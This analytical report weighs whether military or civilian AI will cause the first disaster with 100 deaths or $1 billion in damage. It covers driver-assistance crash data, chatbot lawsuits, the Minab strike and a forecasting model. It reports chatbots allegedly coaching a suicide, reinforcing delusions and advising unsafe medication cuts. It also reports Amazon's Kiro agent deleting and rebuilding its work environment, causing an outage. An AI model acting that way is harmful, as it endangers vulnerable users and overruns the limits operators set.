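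| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | None confirmed | The drone may have selected targets | None established |
| Autonomous drones, Ukraine | None confirmed | Some drones reportedly selected targets | Use in some reported attacks, but no confirmed death |

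## Deaths and losses linked to civilian AI so far

Civilian AI has probably contributed to far more accidents than military AI, but each accident usually kills one or two people. The best-documented deaths involve cars and chatbots. The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX each killed about as many people as the Minab strike, but the software that contributed to them followed fixed rules and did not learn from data.

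### Cars that assist a driver

The best official figures come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It distinguishes driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises, from automated driving systems, which are designed to do all the driving. Tesla's Autopilot and, despite its name, Full Self-Driving (FSD) are driver-assistance systems. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies must report any fatal crash they learn of in which either kind of system was on within 30 seconds of the impact.

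Tesla accounts for about 85% of the driver-assistance reports. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) counts 3,763 Tesla crashes in the federal files. Of these, 826 were in the first half of 2026, up 73% from the same months of 2025. The Dawn Project, which campaigns against Tesla's software, counts 59 deaths since 2021. Tesla Deaths' *Every Tesla Accident Resulting in Death*, which goes back to 2013 and also draws on news coverage, lists 65 deaths with Autopilot through October 2025.

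Nobody outside Tesla can turn these figures into a reliable death rate, because companies need not tell NHTSA how far their cars drive. More crashes may just mean more driving. Tesla publishes its own comparisons, but Senator Markey's office (2026) points out in a letter that they compare Tesla crashes that triggered an airbag with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader group. Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on in the last five seconds before impact, which excludes crashes where the driver took control six seconds before.

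The federal reports show only that a system was in use, which is the loosest of the four tests. Tesla withholds almost all descriptions of the crashes, so journalists have matched the reports to local news. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* had identified nine fatal crashes this way by October 2026, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more in November. These deaths may already be among the 59.

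The software may have played very different roles in two of Electrek's cases. In Lake Mary, Florida, a lorry hit a Tesla stopped in a live lane of an interstate, killing the Tesla's driver. Driver assistance was on, and if it stopped the car there, the crash passes the contribution test and probably the wrong-output test. In Clute, Texas, a Tesla left the road at 104 mph with driver assistance on. Police suspected a medical emergency, so the software may have made no difference.

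The official count is probably too low. According to Consumer Reports (2026), Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when federal investigators called a month after the crash.

Slow reporting also delays repairs. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's FSD failed to detect that glare or something in the air had impaired its cameras, or warned the driver too late. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later and began work on an update the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The investigation was still open in July 2026.

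It covers about 2.4 million cars, so a single fault could in principle cause a serious disaster. At the average US death rate, 2.4 million cars driven 1,000 miles a month each would be involved in about 30 deaths a month. A faulty update would have to cause 100 more deaths within about a month to meet the working definition. A fault common enough to do that would probably be noticed within days, while the rare faults that last for months kill few people at a time.

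### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a better record. Waymo, the largest American operator, reports that its robotaxis drove 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. It says they had 94% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than average drivers would have had in the same areas, or about three instead of 50. Waymo did the analysis itself, but other researchers can check the federal crash reports it used.

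The figures are weaker evidence about deaths alone. At the US average, 220 million miles would produce only two or three deaths, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that comparing death rates would take 275 million miles even if no one died. Waymo's cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,493 crashes for NHTSA and found that the automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of those that happened with the automated driving system on. A stationary car can still contribute to a crash if it has stopped in a dangerous place. But some deaths clearly pass only the use test. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after another car struck him and threw him into a robotaxi, CBS News reports in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*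 (2026).

Every car in a robotaxi fleet runs the same software, so many can fail at once. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped across the city. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). But each robotaxi carries only a few people, so a shared fault would have to cause dozens of fatal crashes to kill 100.

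### Chatbots in court

Most of what the public knows about deaths linked to chatbots comes from lawsuits, which contain allegations rather than findings. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his suicide. By December, according to Fortune (2025), the company faced several similar suits, as well as the first suit to blame a chatbot for a homicide. In the homicide suit, the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself.

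The early rulings mainly decided which cases could continue. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over the Adams and Soelberg deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He held that the suit differed enough from a parallel case to continue, because whether ChatGPT encouraged violence against others is a separate question from whether it encouraged self-harm. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brings suits from several counties together in San Francisco. New suits continue to arrive, including three that Tech Justice Law filed on 16 October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

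In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused the death. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), it is unclear whether other courts will treat chatbots as products, because courts have usually treated software as a service.

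Legal liability also differs from the contribution test. One suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI could win on that argument even if the shooting would have been less likely without the chatbot.

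Chatbots could be contributing to or preventing many suicides without anyone being able to tell. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A 1% change in that risk would mean about 900 more or fewer deaths a year, but it would not appear as a distinct event with a date.

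### Hospitals and benefit offices

Medical errors also tend to affect one patient at a time. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In another suit, a Florida pastor says he delayed seeking care because of the chatbot's advice and then suffered a massive blood clot in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

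In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a specialised model that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The researchers did not measure how many patients died as a result. A missed alert does harm only if it delays care, for instance because staff take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

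The largest financial harm from a learning system may be the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit claims for risk, with nationality as one of the inputs. Officials reviewed the high-scoring claims but could not see the reasons for the scores. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state has since set aside billions of euros for compensation.

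The Dutch scandal's costs alone therefore exceed $1 billion, but it doesn't qualify as a serious AI disaster under the working definition because the harm built up over years. It is also uncertain how much of the harm the model caused. The wrongful accusations began before officials introduced it, and much of the damage came from a harsh rule that made parents repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes.

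Australia's Robodebt scheme caused comparable harm without using machine learning. It unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 welfare recipients, mainly by dividing their yearly income evenly across fortnights and treating the result as what they had earned in each one.

### Hacking and outages

Criminals have used AI in attacks, but the documented losses are far below $1 billion. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. If all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million. That November, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code for 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 targets, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded. In January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong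 paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of colleagues.

Conventional cyberattacks can cost much more. An attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped the carmaker's production for about five weeks, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, put the cost to the country at £1.9 billion. AI is not known to have played a role in the attack. If AI materially contributed to one attack of that size, civilian AI would reach the damage threshold, at least in the variant that includes deliberate misuse. Investigators might never detect AI's contribution, because a fraudulent message or a piece of malicious code may show no sign that a model wrote it.

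On 19 July 2024 an ordinary programming error in an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but the insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

AI agents have caused smaller outages. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to one of its cloud services in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in, interrupting the service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee's access settings rather than the AI. Both may have contributed, since the settings gave the agent too much access and the agent then used it badly.

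### The 737 MAX and Knight Capital

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

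If MCAS counted as AI, each crash would meet all four tests and exceed the threshold of 100 deaths. But engineers wrote its rules by hand, and it followed them exactly. Most people who worry about AI are thinking of systems that learn from data and whose behaviour their makers cannot fully predict.

If any automation counts as AI, the first civilian disaster happened no later than 2018, well before the strikes on Jabalia and Minab. Older military systems would also count, but the Vincennes shooting would not clearly pass the contribution test, because the crew misread correct data. A broad definition therefore supports the view that civilian AI caused serious harm first.

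Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to install new code on one of eight servers, so old code on that server began sending millions of unwanted orders. Automated emails had mentioned an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The program was not AI, and the loss was less than half the threshold. The loss may not count as damage, because much of the money went to other traders.

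### Why civilian AI might still come first

The main reason to expect a civilian disaster first is the scale of use. More than a billion people use AI. If a billion people each make ten requests a day, and one request in a trillion leads to a serious disaster, there will be 3.65 disasters a year. To match that, a military system that handled 5,000 targets a day would have to cause a disaster once in every 500,000 targets, which is two million times the civilian rate per use.

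Companies can also release most AI products without prior approval. Even American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA looks for defects after the cars are on the road. Tesla sent existing cars its system for detecting impaired cameras as a software update. Early release lets companies find and repair faults sooner, but it exposes the public to those faults until they are fixed.

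Agents can cause harm more directly because they can change databases and servers without waiting for a person. Criminals also don't need a regulator's approval, and they choose targets where an interruption will do damage.

One reply is that nearly all civilian uses are harmless when they go wrong. A bad essay or a wrong recipe almost never kills anyone, so counting all ten billion daily requests greatly exaggerates the danger. The requests that could cause serious harm come from systems connected to aircraft, hospitals, power grids or large computer networks. Safety rules cover many of these systems, and human operators can often take over.

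This reply is persuasive, but regulation has gaps. American regulators certified the 737 MAX without fully understanding MCAS, and the US Food and Drug Administration had not reviewed the sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals used. A person who asks a general chatbot about medication bypasses medical approval. Safety rules also protect less against hackers than against honest mistakes.

Judging by the civilian record, a disaster that causes huge financial losses looks more likely than one that kills many people. Conventional software has already caused losses of several billion dollars in a single day, and an AI agent with similar access could do the same. To kill 100 people at once, civilian AI would usually have to control a system that carries or supplies many people, and regulators watch those systems most closely.

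### The civilian cases compared

In these cases, learned AI is not known to have materially contributed to any single event with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The list could still be missing such an event, especially a costly cyberattack in which nobody detected the attackers' use of AI.

| Case | Deaths or cost | AI's role | Tests passed | Single event or accumulated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
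| Tesla driver assistance, US, since 2021 | About 59 deaths | Software was on within 30 seconds of the crash | Use, and stricter tests in some crashes | Accumulated |
| Waymo robotaxis, to March 2026 | About three fatal or serious-injury crashes | Software did all the driving | Use, with the rest depending on the crash | Accumulated |
| Chatbot lawsuits, US | Several alleged deaths, no reliable total | Chatbots allegedly encouraged suicide or violence, or gave unsafe medical advice | Use, with contribution in dispute | Accumulated |
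| Sepsis model, US | Deaths not measured | The model missed 67% of cases | Use, with contribution unknown | Accumulated |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Billions of euros set aside for compensation | A model chose claims for review | Use, probably contribution for some families | Accumulated |
| Robodebt, Australia | A$1.76 billion in unlawful demands | Fixed formula | None, because it was not learned AI | Accumulated |
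| Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | At least 17 victims, total loss unknown | An agent helped to break in and steal data | Use, probably contribution | Linked series of deliberate attacks |
| Jaguar Land Rover attack, 2025 | £1.9 billion | None established | None established | Single event |
| Amazon outage, December 2025 | 13 hours, cost unknown | An agent deleted and rebuilt an environment | Use, contribution, probably wrong output | Single event |
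| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Ordinary programming error | None, because AI did not cause the fault | Single event |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 deaths | Fixed rules pushed the nose down | None as learned AI, all four if any automation counts | Two single events |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | More than $460 million | Old code sent unwanted orders | None as learned AI, all four if any automation counts | Single event |

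## Whether a military failure is recognised as an AI disaster

Armed forces expect to lose soldiers and to kill some civilians, and they have long-established ways of recording both. When an AI error causes such deaths, officers may record them as ordinary losses, and the public may never learn that software played a part. In *Hegseth Dismisses Testimony of US Soldiers* (2026), Zhang reported that Hegseth called the deaths of American troops "tragic" but the "consequence of conflict". An officer could describe the victims of a faulty air-defence system in the same words, although Hegseth was not talking about AI.

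### How an error becomes an ordinary loss

Before a planned strike, American military staff estimate how many civilians it will kill. They consider the weapon's blast, the buildings around the target and the number of people likely to be there at that hour. If the estimate exceeds a limit set for the campaign, a more senior official has to decide whether to approve the strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. The New York Times reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld approved them all.

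The law of war allows a commander to accept some civilian deaths. Its proportionality rule forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain. The rule sets no numerical limit, and it applies to what the commander could expect beforehand. An attack is not unlawful just because it killed twelve civilians when the commander's staff expected five. Officers might blame the seven extra deaths on bad luck, even if software had misjudged how many people were at home.

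Misidentification can disappear from the records more completely. Suppose a classifier labels a repair workshop as a barracks, and a strike kills 40 mechanics. The estimate of civilian deaths covered only people near the building, because the staff assumed that those inside were soldiers. Unless someone investigates, their report will list 40 enemy dead and no civilians. A similar mistake, with no known use of AI, occurred in August 2021, when an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called it a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted the mistake nearly three weeks later, after journalists showed that the supposed bomber was an aid worker.

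Official and independent counts of civilian deaths differ widely as a result. The American-led coalition against Islamic State acknowledged about 1,400 in Iraq and Syria, while Airwars estimated at least 8,000. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq and reported in The New York Times in 2017 that one coalition strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

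### How many deaths the background can hide

Friendly fire also causes so many deaths in ordinary wars that a moderate increase could go unnoticed. In the 1991 Gulf War it killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in action, or 24%. Military planners had traditionally assumed a share of about 2%, but in 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that 15% to 20% was probably closer to the historical norm.

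Suppose an army normally loses 20 soldiers to friendly fire in a war of a certain size, and AI raises the expected number to 25. Chance alone could easily move the total by four or five, so nobody could detect the change from one war's figures. A single error that killed 100 of the army's own soldiers would be impossible to overlook, because that is nearly three times the number killed by friendly fire in the whole Gulf War.

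The risk of overlooking a disaster is greater when the victims are foreign civilians and the deaths are spread out. A fault in one classifier might cause 30 wrongful strikes in a month, each killing four people. Together, the strikes would meet the working definition as a closely linked series that killed 120 people. But each strike would look like a separate, fairly small mistake, and only someone with access to the software's logs could connect them.

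### Learning that AI was involved

Even when a military admits to killing a civilian, it may not establish whether AI helped to choose the target. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) concerns Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died in an American strike in Iraq in February 2024. The strike was part of an operation that hit more than 85 targets. That month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said computer vision had helped to find targets for the operation. The military later admitted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence, but they say they received no compensation.

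A Central Command spokesperson told Airwars that an internal inquiry had found no indication of AI in the targeting process, but then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. The second statement makes the first much less reassuring, because an inquiry could miss the use of AI if nobody had recorded it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found that they examined whether civilians had died, but not what technology was used to choose the target.

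In the best-documented cases, AI's role became public long after the deaths did.

| Strike | When the deaths became public | When AI's role became public |
|---|---|---|
| Barisha, October 2019 | Within weeks | 2026 |
| Jabalia, October 2023 | Immediately | April 2025 |
| Minab, February 2026 | Immediately | Maven's general role in March, its reported recommendation of the site in September |

The military's rejection of the Barisha survivor's claim shows that a case can also fail earlier, when officials decide whether the dead were civilians.

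### Why civilian failures leave more evidence

Outsiders can usually force a civilian company to explain a failure. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. She survived. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, after regulators accused the company of withholding video, and in November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. By the end of January it had published a detailed technical account of what the software detected and did.

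Victims of military errors have far fewer ways to obtain such an account. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had built the Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 1992, largely because American law shields the government, and in that case its suppliers, from claims over combat. The government later paid compensation voluntarily. Without a trial, the families could not use the courts to demand design documents from the makers, whereas the families suing OpenAI can seek the company's internal records as evidence.

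Routine deaths in civilian life can also hide an AI error. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and nobody examines the software in every car involved. But a civilian event that killed 100 people at once would almost certainly lead to an independent inquiry, and investigators would probably obtain the system's logs. In war, the force that made the mistake often controls both the site's records and the inquiry.

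### How officials reacted to Minab

The strike on the school in Minab is a good test of whether armies can treat a large failure as an ordinary loss. In this case, the strike was recognised as a disaster. Reuters reported within a week that an initial American inquiry had found US forces probably responsible. At an emergency debate in late March, UN human rights chief Volker Türk urged the US to finish its investigation, according to The Express Tribune's *UN rights chief urges US to conclude probe* (2026).

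In July, more than two dozen senators gave the administration a week to disclose its findings on the school strike and also demanded a plan to prevent a repeat, Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). If Iran's figure of more than 175 dead is correct, according to their article, no American military error had killed so many civilians since 1991, when US forces hit an Iraqi shelter and killed more than 400.

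American officials did not argue that a military gain made the deaths at Minab acceptable. They came closest in May, when Admiral Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active Iranian cruise missile base. But Human Rights Watch (2026) had found no evidence of a military target in or near the school grounds at the time. In June, President Trump denied responsibility, saying, "I don't think it was us."

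The UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covered Minab and a strike the same day on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd, which killed 22 civilians by the mission's count. Central Command denies responsibility for Lamerd. The investigators said US forces had acted recklessly, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), and recklessness can be enough for a war crime.

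The finding is not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it. The State Department accused the UN Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, of anti-American bias. That charge is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) describes how the report also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity. Shalev reports that the investigators had written to Washington three times and received no reply.

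A war-crime finding depends on what the attackers knew and what precautions they took, so it could apply equally to a strike planned without AI. A government can therefore come under intense pressure over a strike without having to explain its software.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's inquiry could settle much of the dispute about Maven's role. It had been nearly finished for months when Hegseth's advisers told staff it would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Representative Jason Crow had asked Hegseth for a release date by 26 October. On 23 October, EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon had not announced one.

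Wartime inquiries can be faster than this. In March 2017, an American strike in Mosul brought down a building full of civilians. Ten weeks later, Central Command published its findings, accepting that at least 105 civilians had died and explaining why it thought the building had collapsed. The delay over Minab is therefore better evidence of political secrecy than of an army treating deaths as routine. Both keep AI's role out of the public record, but an election or a leak can end secrecy quickly.

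Public suspicion of AI began before the inquiry had reached any findings. Less than a month after the strike, Livingstone connected it with military AI in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Oliverio reports that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told lawmakers at the congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Some people already call Minab an AI disaster, while others blame an old database and the officers who trusted it. The inquiry's findings could strengthen either view.

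### More AI checks at Central Command

Central Command changed its targeting procedures before the findings were public. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven to make dozens of changes to the software. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and must follow stricter rules for rechecking planned targets.

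These changes do not prove that Maven contributed to the strike, because a sensible commander would want software to catch outdated entries even if every mistake at Minab was made by people. Some of the changes directly address the known failure, since a school's own website and entrance should conflict with a database entry that lists it as a military site.

Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself, so an analyst has to act on the warning. At Minab, senior commanders reportedly bypassed existing warnings. The new checks could also falsely reassure analysts who treat the absence of a flag as confirmation. If Maven wrongly reports that a school shows no sign of civilian use, the error will be easier to attribute to AI than the one at Minab, provided the military keeps the log and someone outside the military can read it.

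### Why this strike became visible

The Minab strike was unusually hard to ignore for several reasons. Most of the victims were children, whom no one could plausibly record as enemy fighters. They died in a single strike, which *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls the deadliest reported strike of the war. It happened on the first day of the war, when the world's press was watching closely and Iran had strong reason to publicise the deaths.

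The building was also easy to investigate from abroad. Human Rights Watch used 40 satellite images spanning 25 years and verified 14 videos and photographs taken just after the attack, according to Inkstick. The missile was a Tomahawk, which only the United States was firing in that war.

Suppose the same targeting error had occurred six weeks later, at night, and had killed 110 men sleeping in a workers' hostel beside a remote base. The death toll would still exceed the threshold. But the American report might list the men as members of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran might prefer not to discuss the base, and foreign journalists might never reach it. Minab shows that the absorption argument can fail for a large and conspicuous mistake, but it is much weaker evidence that the argument would fail in a case like the hostel.

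### First harm and first recognised harm

The prediction about military AI can mean that military AI will cause the first serious disaster, or that it will cause the first event widely called an AI disaster. Recording military AI failures as ordinary events of war weakens only the second claim, because the harm is the same even if a report calls 100 victims enemy fighters.

AI disasters can be recognised in a different order from the one in which they happen. The public did not learn of AI's role in the Jabalia strike of October 2023 until about 18 months later. If a civilian AI system had killed 100 people in 2024, most people would have called that the first AI disaster, even if the Jabalia strike counts as a serious earlier one. They might have kept doing so after the report about Jabalia appeared.

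Absorption could make the first claim more likely to be true. An army that records a software error as bad luck has no reason to repair the software, so the fault remains for the next strike. Central Command changed Maven after Minab, when the deaths had become impossible to dismiss, but nobody is known to have changed it because of al-Rawi.

People may also blame AI for harm without confirming that it was responsible. News reports said that a Kargu-2 drone had killed autonomously, for example, though nobody had confirmed it. As AI becomes common in military headquarters, people may blame it for strikes that would have happened anyway, and a government may welcome that explanation if it protects senior officers. The first widely recognised AI disaster could therefore be a military one in which AI made no difference.

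Anyone putting a probability on the prediction therefore has to choose between the two claims before deciding how much weight to give absorption. Forecasting sites mostly settle questions using published reports, so their users are largely betting on whether a disaster will be recognised as an AI disaster. Manifold's question about 1,000 deaths explicitly asks whether AI will be "blamed" for them.

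## Estimating which sector comes first

A forecaster needs two hazard rates to turn the arguments into a probability: *m*, the expected number of serious military AI disasters per year, and *c*, the same figure for civilian AI. The simplest model keeps both rates constant and assumes that a disaster in one sector does not affect the chance of a disaster in the other.

### The two-rate model

Divide each year into *n* very short slices. The chance of a military disaster in any one slice is *m*/*n*, so the chance of *T* years without one is (1 − *m*/*n*) multiplied by itself *nT* times. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−*mT*), where exp is the exponential function. The same reasoning gives exp(−*cT*) for civilian AI. Multiplying the two gives the chance that neither sector has a disaster, so:

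*chance of at least one disaster within T years = 1 − exp(−(m + c)T)*

Now take the slice in which the first disaster happens. A slice has a chance *m*/*n* of a military disaster and (*m* + *c*)/*n* of a disaster of either kind, since two in the same slice are too unlikely to matter. Dividing one by the other cancels *n*:

*chance that the military comes first = m/(m + c)*

Sigman (2016), in *Review of the exponential distribution*, derives the same formula by integration and also shows that which event happens first is independent of when that event happens. If the rates are right, a first disaster next month is exactly as likely to be military as a first disaster in 2035.

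Suppose *m* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.2. The probability that military AI causes the first disaster is then 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The chance of at least one disaster is 39% within a year and 92% within five years. A forecaster who predicts that military AI will cause the first disaster and that it will happen within five years has a 55% chance of being right (0.60 × 0.92).

These inputs are invented to illustrate what a forecaster would have to believe. A military rate of 0.3 a year would result from one 30-day air campaign a year with two wrongful strikes a day, if AI contributed to every wrongful strike and one in 200 killed at least 100 people. If people make ten billion requests a day to civilian AI, a civilian rate of 0.2 a year means that about one request in 18 trillion leads to a disaster. Nobody has good evidence on either ratio.

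### Adding the chance of recognition

To estimate which sector will cause the first recognised disaster, a forecaster multiplies each sector's disaster rate by the chance that the public learns of AI's part. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes*, a chapter on events that occur at random times, proves that this method is valid if each event has the same chance of being recognised, independently of the others.

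If the public recognises 40% of military disasters and 90% of civilian ones, the rates of recognised disasters are 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for the military and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for civilians. The military then has a 0.12/0.30, or 40%, chance of causing the first recognised disaster, although it still has a 60% chance of causing the first disaster overall. If the public recognised 60% of military disasters instead of 40%, the two sectors would be equally likely to cause the first recognised one.

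Slow recognition of military disasters lowers the military's share further. AI's role in the Jabalia strike took 18 months to emerge. If that delay were typical of military disasters, and civilian ones came to light at once, the military's share would fall from 40% to about 31%, because a civilian disaster could happen during the delay.

### How the arguments change the inputs

Each row of the table changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example alone. The sizes of the changes are also invented.

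| Argument | Change | Chance that the military comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | *m* = 0.3, *c* = 0.2 | 60% |
| Lethal weapons, enemies and haste make disasters more common | *m* rises to 0.45 | 69% |
| Slow procurement delays military AI | *m* is zero for two years | 40% |
| Testing removes 15% of the military hazard | *m* falls to 0.255 | 56% |
| Human review prevents a third of military disasters | *m* falls to 0.2 | 50% |
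| Civilian AI gains access to more critical systems | *c* doubles to 0.4 | 43% |
| Armies absorb failures as ordinary losses | Only recognition changes | 60%, but 40% for the first recognised disaster |

A delay of *d* years multiplies the military's chance by exp(−*cd*), the probability that civilian AI gets through the delay without a disaster.

A forecaster who bases *m* on errors in recent wars has already included the effects of enemies and haste, because those wars had both. Raising *m* to account for them would count them twice and exaggerate the military risk. Estimates from peacetime tests do need to be raised to account for enemies and haste.

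Uncertainty about the rates also changes the answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks *m* is equally likely to be 0.55, if the coming years bring large wars, or 0.05, if they do not. The average is still 0.3. But the military's chance of coming first is 73% with large wars and 20% without them, which averages to 47%, below the 60% that the average rate gives. The forecaster therefore has to apply the formula to each scenario separately and then average the results. Uncertainty about *c* raises the military's chance instead.

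Real rates also change from month to month, and the military rate probably jumps when a war starts. If both rates rise in the same proportion, the first disaster tends to come sooner, but the odds that it is military rather than civilian stay the same. A war could raise both rates to some extent, since it may bring cyberattacks on power grids as well as air strikes.

### When the first disaster may already have happened

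If the reports about Maven are accurate, then under the contribution test the first disaster was probably military and has already happened, at Minab. Forecasting the "first" disaster would then mostly mean judging evidence from February 2026.

A forecaster can combine that judgment with the two-rate model. Suppose the forecaster is 70% confident that Minab passes the contribution test and that no civilian event came before it. If Minab does not count, the question is still open and the two-rate model applies. With the rates in the example, the probability that military AI causes serious harm first is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60, or 88%.

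Under the no-approval test, Minab does not count, and the forecaster needs new rates for this narrower kind of disaster. Both rates will be lower, and the military rate will probably fall further, because people still approve most strikes while many civilian agents act without approval. If *m* were 0.05 and *c* were 0.1, the military disaster would come first a third of the time.

OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), a software-written summary from May, attributes more than 160 deaths in Iran to an "AI-enabled target recognition error", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. If a forecasting question accepted such summaries as proof, it could resolve as "military first" without anyone having established what Maven did.

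Past events can also help to estimate the rates for the *next* disaster, which a government needs to know when deciding where to spend money. In the four years since the start of 2023, military AI has caused one qualifying event if only Minab counts, or two with Jabalia, which suggests a rate of 0.25 or 0.5 a year. However, a single event in four years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate from about 0.006 to 1.4 a year. Four years without a known civilian disaster are compatible with a civilian rate of up to 0.75 a year, by the same rule of three that applies to weapons tests. The record suggests that the military rate *m* is larger than the civilian rate *c*, but it is far too short to show this.

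### A threshold of 10,000 deaths

A higher threshold lowers each rate because only disasters that are big enough still count. Most of the military cases that matter at 100 deaths are then excluded. A conventional missile can kill everyone in a school or an airliner, but to kill 10,000 people an error would probably have to start a war, involve nuclear weapons or break a large dam. Civilian disasters that cost billions but kill few people are also excluded. The remaining civilian cases are mainly epidemics and long failures of essential services.

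Suppose one military disaster in 1,000 grows that large, and one civilian disaster in 100. The rates become 0.0003 and 0.002, and the military's chance of coming first falls from 60% to 13%. If automated forces tended to escalate, so that one military disaster in 50 grew that large, the chance would instead rise to 75%. Evidence about escalation and biological risk is much more useful for choosing between these figures than evidence about mistaken strikes, which cannot settle the choice.

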